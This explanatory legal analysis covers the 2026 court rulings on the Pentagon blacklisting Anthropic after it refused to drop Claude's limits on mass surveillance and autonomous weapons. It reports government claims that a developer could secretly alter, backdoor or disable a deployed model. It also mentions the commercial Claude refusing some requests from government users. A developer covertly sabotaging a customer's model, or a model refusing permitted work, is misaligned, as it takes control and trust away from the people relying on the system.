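# What the August 2026 Anthropic ruling means for AI developers that limit government use of their models

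## What did Anthropic refuse, and how did the government respond?

Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a family of large language models (systems that answer questions in ordinary language and, with access to tools, carry out tasks on their own). In February 2026 the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Donald Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded by ordering every federal agency, and every company that does business with the military, to cut ties with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate order, under a different statute, that keeps Claude out of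 the military's supply chain.

The August ruling is Judge Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The parties do not dispute most of the history in it. The September appeals decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, and "the Pentagon" refers to the same body.

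### The two limits

A usage policy is the part of a software contract that lists what the customer may not do with the product. Anthropic's policy for Claude was looser for the military than for the public. By January 2026, the military version allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in words Judge Lin quotes in the August ruling, and those were the only two prohibitions Anthropic ultimately refused to give up.

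Judge Lin did not define the two phrases, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), came closer to doing so in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that choose and attack their targets with no human involved. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. He objected to mass domestic surveillance but supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The limits therefore did not restrict most military uses, and as far as Amodei knew, they had never slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude.

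The commercial version of Claude has two protections besides its usage policy: training that shapes how the model behaves, and safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see and which don't affect the model's behavior. Judge Lin therefore treated the military usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the military did with Claude. The majority in the September appeals decision gave much more weight to the training and to occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users.

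### The "all lawful uses" term

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits applied throughout. Judge Lin found no documented supply chain concern about Anthropic in the government's files from those years.

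The dispute began in autumn 2025 during talks about GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models. (It went live that December, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.) The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two.

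Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on the customer, and the supplier cannot add limits based on its own judgment about its product. This matters to the supplier only if its limits are stricter than the law, as Anthropic's plainly were on surveillance. Amodei objected that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he wrote that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. But he also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance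 because AI could do more with the data the government can legally buy.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, written by Judge Lin in March, fairly summarizes the Pentagon's position that it, and not a private company, must judge which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. The worry had some basis. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement a commander would understandably dislike. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought one beyond the usage policy itself.

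On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to every AI supplier. In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told senior officers that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend.

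### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Judge Lin's August ruling gives an account of the meeting that the government does not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger the security of government systems, and would stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

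Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He also wrote that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor and that Anthropic would help with the move if it did.

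At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post, he forbade the military's contractors to do business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

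### What each order covered

People often run these orders together as "the blacklisting", but they bound different people, and one of them is still in force.

| Order | Whom it bound | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide ban (Trump, 27 February) | Every federal agency | Permanently, after a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon; Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March |
| Contractor boycott (Hegseth, 27 February) | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the military, in all its business | No end date; Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March |
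| Section 3252 designation (3 March) | The Pentagon and its contractors, when buying for national security systems | Permanently; Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March |
| Section 4713 designation (3 March) | The Pentagon, and its contractors in their work for it | In force since March |

The government-wide ban covered agencies with no military role, and many of them acted immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

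The contractor boycott was potentially the most damaging order because it applied regardless of what a company sold to the military. Read literally, it barred a firm that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to run its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to order this. They argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, but he never withdrew the order. Anthropic estimated that the orders together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood.

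The designations were narrower. Section 3252 is a military procurement statute, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on the Pentagon's networks. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from "covered systems", which are information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It gives him no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. On 5 March, the day after the letter arrived, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department. In court, the Justice Department largely agreed. Its lawyers accepted that contractors could go on using Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic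 Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon's own instructions of 5 March were broader, telling staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days and applying the prohibition to all contracts with the defense industry.

Hegseth made the other designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security that covers federal agencies generally. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes the judges, who described it as a finding that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic presents a supply chain risk to national security. Negotiations had not stopped. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are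 very close here."

### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company filed two court challenges on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged the two posts and the Section 3252 designation. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit because the 2018 law allows only that court to hear such challenges. The outcomes differ because the judges were reviewing different orders under differently worded statutes, and because they disagreed about motive. Judge Lin saw the government's actions as punishment for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw the Pentagon as excluding a supplier over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

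On 26 March Judge Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops one side from acting until the court decides the case. It restored the situation that existed before the posts of 27 February, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

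Anthropic asked judges in Washington for a stay, an order suspending the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. The judges refused on 8 April. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary and docket of the case, reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the refusal "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and held oral argument on 19 May.

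Neither case went to trial. In San Francisco both sides asked for a ruling on the papers alone, as Roger Parloff explained while following the hearing for the legal site Lawfare. Such a ruling, called summary judgment, is a final decision that a judge may give when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. For the claims about the designation, the main papers were the administrative record, the file of documents behind an agency's decision. A court examines that file to see whether the evidence allowed the agency to decide as it did. "The record is slim", Judge Lin wrote in the August ruling. The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

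The judge ruled for Anthropic on its free speech claim and on its claims that the government had given it no notice or chance to respond and that the designation violated Section 3252. She rejected a separate argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction for seven days.

The D.C. Circuit then ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep its power to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed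 rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

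## Why did the court find that Anthropic was punished for its speech?

The First Amendment bars US officials from punishing a person or company for protected speech, even through a step they could lawfully take for another reason. By 27 February, Anthropic had refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government for demanding it. Judge Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for the criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the punishment to the refusal. The Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) confuses the refusal with the criticism in its headline. The First Amendment claim depends heavily on which of the two led to the punishment, because a customer can normally respond to a refusal by buying elsewhere.

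### The test for retaliation

Judge Lin sits on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which follows the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under those precedents, a company that alleges retaliation must first show that it engaged in activity the Constitution protects, that the government responded in a way that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity, and that the protected activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in the response.

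Officials often act for several reasons, and a substantial reason need not be the only one. So even after the company has shown all this, the government can still win by proving that it would have, and not just could have, acted the same way without any wish to retaliate. The claim then fails even if an official held a grudge, as the Ninth Circuit repeated in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a case about federal employees' unions.

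Because Judge Lin decided the case on summary judgment, she also had to read ambiguous evidence in the government's favor. She could rule for Anthropic only if no reasonable factfinder could have sided with the government, so showing that retaliation was the more likely explanation was not enough.

### Speech in the middle of a contract negotiation

The government's lawyers denied that the case involved speech, arguing that statements with any connection to contract negotiations fall outside the First Amendment. This argument has some merit. A supplier who tells a customer "we won't sell on those terms" is mostly declining an offer, and courts would face many constitutional cases if every such sentence counted as protected speech.

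Judge Lin relied on two Supreme Court decisions in reply. *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) concerned fees that public employees had to pay to unions. The justices concluded that a union bargaining with a state over pay and benefits is speaking about a public matter, because how much a state spends on its employees is of great public concern. Judge Lin reasoned that the limits on the government's use of advanced AI are a public matter too, even when they come up in contract talks.

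In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. The justices rejected the argument that the First Amendment was irrelevant merely because the regulator had targeted the group's "business practices and relationships". Hegseth's boycott is a close parallel, since he also tried to cut a speaker off from the companies it dealt with. *Vullo* is therefore relevant to the means the government used against Anthropic, while *Janus* is relevant to what Anthropic said about its limits. However, neither decision establishes that refusing a contract term is speech.

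In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the same subject. He also explained Anthropic's position to Hegseth in person before publishing his refusal. In the August ruling Judge Lin counted both the public statements and the private explanations as protected speech. This rule is generous to developers, because a company can hardly refuse a term without telling the customer, and most would also explain why. But she relied almost entirely on the public statements to determine the government's motive, because officials had responded calmly to the private ones for months.

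The government did not dispute that its response would deter an ordinary speaker. Before the March injunction, over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Those reactions show how much the orders could hurt a company's business, but two outside briefs give more direct evidence of the effect on speech. In one, 38 people who work in AI wrote that the orders discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. In the other, trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic kept talking about the dispute, but this made no difference because the test is whether the government's response would deter a speaker of ordinary firmness.

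The D.C. Circuit majority agreed with Judge Lin on both of these points. In a passage that law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects Anthropic's advocacy" and that excluding Claude was plainly serious enough to count. The two courts disagreed only about whether the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

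### The evidence of motive

Judge Lin inferred the motive from what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men were criticizing Anthropic's opinions and how it expressed them, and they did so the day after Amodei's public statement.

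Both men also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Department of War. Judge Lin took this to mean public pressure, noting that the private talks had been respectful and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That is a sensible reading, but the posts also support another, in which the strong-arming was the contract term itself. In the same sentence, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "force them to obey their Terms of Service", and Hegseth went on to complain about the terms of service too.

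The way the punishment was announced is better evidence. Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media before anyone had begun the formal process for finding a supply chain risk. Judge Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic quickly.

The Michael memo, the analysis behind the Section 3252 designation, is harder to dismiss than angry social media posts because it was the department's official reasoning. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, had exploited the negotiations for its own public relations, and had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because he listed the company's press statements among his reasons for the penalty, it is very hard to argue that speech played no part.

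*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the 30 July hearing, reports that the government's lawyer, James Harlow, listed Anthropic's public disclosure of the dispute among the reasons the Pentagon had lost trust in the company. Harlow argued that courts allow officials to treat speech as evidence of intent. That is generally true, and a supplier that announced a plan to sabotage the army's software could not complain if the army took it seriously, but Anthropic had announced no such plan. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would promise whatever the Pentagon wanted and then carry out the sabotage, and would be the least likely to take a public stand on usage restrictions.

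Harlow also cited an internal message in which Amodei criticized the department's leaders. The message could have influenced the designation only if officials had seen it, and nothing in the record suggested they had. The government's index dates the news article that published the message to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

Michael's memo is excellent evidence that speech was a substantial motive, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon would have held back if Anthropic had kept quiet. Michael described a risk that rose in stages. It increased when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when (by his account) the company claimed a right to approve operations. It rose further with the hostility in the press, and finally when an Anthropic executive asked questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin wrote that the memo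 "principally" blamed the public relations and the press, but Michael did not rank his reasons that way, and the first two have nothing to do with public criticism.

### Would a silent refusal have brought the same punishment?

The government's best argument was that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had turned down the term without saying anything in public, because the department would still have seen the same risk. Its lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the orders came only after it refused to drop its limits. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be odd if the statements were the problem.

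Judge Lin replied that the government had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years while clearing the company for classified work and praising its product. If the limits alone made Anthropic a security threat, officials would probably have noticed sooner. The private talks were no more hostile than these earlier dealings. The government cited one email in which Michael mentioned trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. Nobody on the government's side mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

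Judge Lin also treated the continuing negotiations as evidence against the government. While Michael and Amodei were still exchanging drafts, Hegseth and Trump publicly threatened and then punished the company. She inferred that officials could accept Anthropic's private position but objected to its public one. She thought the record plausibly showed that they would have quietly made a deal once they had finished punishing the company publicly.

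Judge Lin's remaining reply concerned a summer filing in which government lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that if the government feared this, Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing, so its refusal to sign can't have been the real cause. This is the least convincing of her replies. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that signing *would* avoid the designation, and Judge Lin herself thought a deal was still possible in March. The filing is better evidence that the government had changed its explanation. Mongan argued at the hearing that the memo was mainly about Anthropic interfering with models already in use, and that the government switched to future models once Anthropic had shown that such interference was impossible.

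The two years without conflict are a problem for both sides. Judge Lin cited them as evidence that the Pentagon did not mind Anthropic's limits, and the D.C. Circuit majority cited them as evidence that it did not mind the company's advocacy either. According to the passage in Reason, Judge Katsas noted that the Pentagon had taken no action against Anthropic in 2024 or 2025 and had gone on negotiating after the January essay. Both the limits and the advocacy existed from the beginning, so neither can explain by itself why the punishment came in February 2026. The Pentagon's policy of insisting on "all lawful uses" and the public quarrel about it were new that winter. The new policy is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop tolerating a limit it had accepted before, and Judge Lin's argument from the old relationship does not really account for that.

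### The problem of the ultimatum

Hegseth's ultimatum is the hardest fact to reconcile with Judge Lin's account. Hegseth told Amodei to accept the term or face the designation, but did not tell him to stop giving interviews. If Hegseth meant what he said, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, even if it kept criticizing the Pentagon, and would have been designated for refusing even if it had stayed silent. Both cases suggest that the refusal was decisive.

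Hegseth issued the threat two days before Amodei published his refusal, so the published refusal can't have provoked it. Anger at that statement also doesn't easily explain how far the orders reached, because Hegseth had already threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department.

Anthropic's earlier speech may still have provoked the threat. By 24 February the dispute had been in the papers for weeks, and Hegseth had already responded in public, saying the department would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". When the deadline came, he could also easily have turned to one of the many other vendors he had boasted of at the meeting. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would want a different supplier, but not why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude as well.

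Even that could have an explanation that does not involve speech. Hegseth may have threatened something drastic to make Anthropic sign, then carried it out so that the next supplier would believe him. That would be bad procurement practice, and perhaps unlawful under the procurement statutes, but it would punish Anthropic for its bargaining position rather than its speech. Judge Lin used the ultimatum as evidence of timing, because it came during heavy press coverage, but she did not discuss the condition Hegseth had attached to it.

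Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic refused and spoke at the same time. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, wrote that the claim hinges on punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" the company's position. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown, quoted in Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, attributed the excessive punishment to Anthropic saying no "forcefully and publicly". Both descriptions are fair, but the constitutional claim depends entirely on the public expression, because the Pentagon was free to respond to the refusal itself by changing suppliers.

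The D.C. Circuit majority thought the matter was simpler. In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. In September, Judge Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a good basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He gave more weight to the parts about business, such as Hegseth's demand for unrestricted access and his description of Anthropic as a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon. Judge Henderson would have decided the case on the statute and did not address the speech question.

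The courts disagreed partly because they applied different rules and reviewed different orders. Under Judge Katsas's version of the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In San Francisco, it had to prove only that its speech was a substantial motive, and then the burden passed to the government. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed only one designation, not the government-wide ban or the boycott, which look the most like punishment. Hegseth may have excluded Claude from military systems because of the refusal, and he and Trump may have gone further because of the criticism. But this does not fully reconcile the decisions, because Judge Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation. Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, after the same negotiations, so it would be surprising if he had a different motive for each.

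The evidence that Anthropic's speech was one of the government's reasons is very strong, but there is real doubt about whether it was the decisive one. That doubt would help Anthropic at a trial, where the government has to prove that it would have acted even without the speech. But it helps the government on summary judgment, because a judge should not decide motive without a trial if reasonable people could disagree about it.

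### Does the government get more leeway as a customer?

Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it is running its own operations than when it is governing the public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court weighed a schoolteacher's right to speak against the employer's interest in working efficiently. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing test to independent contractors, in a case about a Kansas county that had ended a contract. The government wanted Judge Lin to use the *Pickering* test because Anthropic was a contractor.

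Judge Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had used its powers as a sovereign, not as a customer. In the earlier cases, officials had ended a contract, refused to award one or stopped using a business. An ordinary customer could not have imposed the government-wide ban or the contractor boycott. She added that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company deters others, and she regarded an effort to change a whole industry's behavior as regulation.

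She had pressed Harlow on this at the hearing, asking in one hypothetical about a government billboard that warned others not to do business with a drone company. Harlow conceded, in Parloff's account, that this was getting closer to regulatory power, but he maintained that a message aimed at other contractors stays within Pickering. He also called "sovereign" imprecise, because everything the government does is sovereign. He had a point about the public example. Deterrence alone can't take a case outside Pickering, because any contractor who hears that a critic has lost a contract may decide to keep quiet. The ban and the boycott are much stronger grounds for treating the case as outside Pickering.

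Mongan had asked for a broader ruling, arguing that Pickering should not apply because supplying advanced AI to the military is nothing like an employee's work. Judge Lin did not adopt this argument. If a developer criticizes the Pentagon and loses only its contract, a court would probably still apply the Pickering balancing test and give the government's interests more weight.

Her decision to assess the two posts and the designation as a whole also mattered. She wrote that the government had conceded this was the right approach, but the answer Parloff recorded was more guarded. Harlow said that the President and the Secretary have different powers and that each defendant acts under its own authority. The Section 3252 designation would look much more like a purchasing decision than the boycott does if an appeals court considered it separately.

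Judge Lin applied the Pickering test anyway and reached the same result. The government argued that Anthropic's speech was not a matter of public concern because the company was only objecting to a contract. She disagreed because Anthropic was discussing what limits should apply to the government's use of the most advanced AI. She then had to weigh Anthropic's right to speak against the government's interest in security.

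On that interest, Harlow argued for the government that an army can take a rifle apart to see whether the maker followed the specification, but nobody can do this with an AI model, and each new version is another chance to slip in a hidden restriction. The buyer therefore has to trust the seller. The Pentagon said it had stopped trusting Anthropic because the company set usage limits and questioned the department's position, the executive asked questions about a military operation, and the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Mongan replied that every developer's models are opaque, so the government needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

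Judge Lin found that officials had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with military operations or planned to. She also held that the orders went far beyond the risk. Even if a model in a weapons system might be tampered with, that did not justify banning Claude from agencies with no security role or stopping a contractor from using it in unrelated work.

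Officials also had not acted as if they feared Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act, on the basis that Anthropic was essential. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. The Mythos evidence is a little weaker than the rest, because officials might trust a model to find software flaws and still not want it near weapons. But Michael tried to sign a contract with Anthropic two days after calling it an unacceptable threat, which is very difficult to explain if he believed what he had written.

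Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and Judge Lin accepted that she owed it some deference. But she was alarmed by how far the argument from trust could go. At the hearing, she asked Harlow whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and he would not answer yes or no.

### The union case and a possible appeal

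An appeal from Judge Lin's ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, which must follow its own decision in the union case but not the D.C. Circuit's decision. The union decision is the precedent most likely to help the government.

In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that excluded many federal agencies from the collective bargaining law. The law lets a president exclude agencies whose primary work is intelligence, investigation or national security. In a fact sheet published with the order, the White House complained about "hostile Federal unions" and unions that had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". Six unions representing about 800,000 employees sued, alleging retaliation for their lawsuits and criticism. A district judge blocked the order, relying heavily on the fact sheet. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block in February 2026 and issued an amended opinion in June.

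The appeals judges assumed, without deciding, that the unions had made out a case of retaliation. They ruled for the government because Trump would have signed the order anyway. The order contained no hostile language, and the fact sheet, taken as a whole, was about bargaining rules that made security agencies harder to manage. The judges did not think the law required them to read the fact sheet "in the worst possible light", especially when a president was making a national security decision. They also would not infer a grudge from the unions' point that the order spared some police officers and firefighters but not the prison staff whom one of the suing unions represents.

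Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic's case "bears no resemblance" to the union case. The hostile remarks in the union case were in a separate sheet of talking points, while Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the orders themselves. The executive order in the union case also had a legitimate basis in national security, but she could not find one for the sweeping bans on Anthropic.

Her distinction seems right for the government-wide ban and the boycott, because the posts themselves were the orders and there is no neutral document behind them. It is less secure for the Section 3252 designation. Hegseth's formal letter of 3 March uses the dry language of the statute, much as the executive order did, and Harlow argued at the hearing that this letter, not the February post, was the Secretary's real action. If the appeals judges agreed, the insults in the post would look a lot like the fact sheet. Anthropic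 could answer that the designation rests on the analysis in the Michael memo, which includes complaints about the press. The government would ask the judges to read the memo as a whole, as they did with the fact sheet, and would point to the passages about contract terms and operations.

The cases are also alike in the government's motives, so "no resemblance" is too strong. Trump objected to the unions' bargaining because it got in the way of managing agencies, and he also objected to their criticism of him. The Ninth Circuit held that he could act on the first objection even if he also had the second. The government argues that it could likewise act on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, even if it also objected to the company's speech.

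The union case also has limits as a precedent. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, and the judges said repeatedly that they were ruling on the record as it stood. The district judge had apparently not considered whether Trump would have signed the order anyway, whereas Judge Lin considered that question at length and on a full record. In a separate opinion, Judge John Owens warned that appeals from preliminary injunctions may offer little guidance on how a case should finally be decided. He also noted that what an official would have done without the retaliatory motive is purely a question of fact. If the Ninth Circuit decided that the ultimatum leaves room for reasonable disagreement about Hegseth's motive, it would usually send the First Amendment claim back for a trial.

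## Why was refusing a contract term not a supply chain risk?

Section 3252, the procurement statute behind the designation that Judge Lin struck down, lets the Secretary of War keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an enemy will sabotage or tamper with them. In the August ruling, she held that openly refusing a contract term does not create that risk. She also held that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, and that the government had to give Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. These holdings are stronger than the First Amendment one because they don't depend on whether Anthropic's refusal or its criticism did more to provoke the government.

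### The definition

Congress defined a supply chain risk, in a section of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, as the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, but it must serve to spy on the system or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use. Congress did not define "adversary" in that section. The adversary need not be the supplier, since a foreign intelligence service could slip malicious code into an honest company's product, but the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic itself was the adversary.

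Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, argued in his memo of 2 March that the company was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". The definition's wording offers a little support for this, since a usage limit does deny the military one use of a system and "otherwise subvert" is a broad phrase. But the phrase comes straight after "sabotage" and "maliciously", and it is hard to see how a supplier subverts a customer with a restriction that the customer can read in the contract before signing.

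Judge Lin read the definition as "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found the same concern in the statute's history. The Senate committee that proposed it in 2010 was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She objected to calling Anthropic's conduct sabotage, but she did not rule that an American company could never be a supply chain risk. A domestic supplier that hid malicious code in its product would presumably still fit the definition.

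By the summer, government lawyers were relying less on the contract term and more on a prediction. They argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way, and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's expertise in predicting this. This was a better argument, because the statute covers the risk of sabotage and the Pentagon does not have to wait for sabotage to happen. The *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard warning to bidders in the Pentagon's procurement regulations (DFARS), also allows the government to consider public and non-public information about a supplier, including intelligence.

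Judge Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but she still wanted some reason to expect a covert act. The government pointed to Anthropic's statements in the press and one executive's question about a military operation, and she could not see how either led to sabotage. She also worried that the government's argument had no clear limit. Congress allowed these exclusions only when "necessary to protect national security". If the Secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant or difficult to trust, that condition would mean very little, and so would the protections other laws give contractors.

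### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Most of Michael's memo was about the risk that Anthropic would interfere with Claude while troops were relying on it. He wrote that the company could "disable its technology", or change the model's behavior in the middle of an operation, if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "backdoors" and of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If Anthropic had been able to do these things, the Pentagon would have had a real reason to worry about its intentions.

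Anthropic trains Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, and hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then run their own security tests. Testers give the model prompts that resemble its intended work and compare its answers with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The model goes into operation after the Pentagon approves it.

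Once installed, the model cannot change or degrade by itself, which rules out drift in Michael's sense. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It also cannot send out a patch, as the maker of ordinary software might. To change Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

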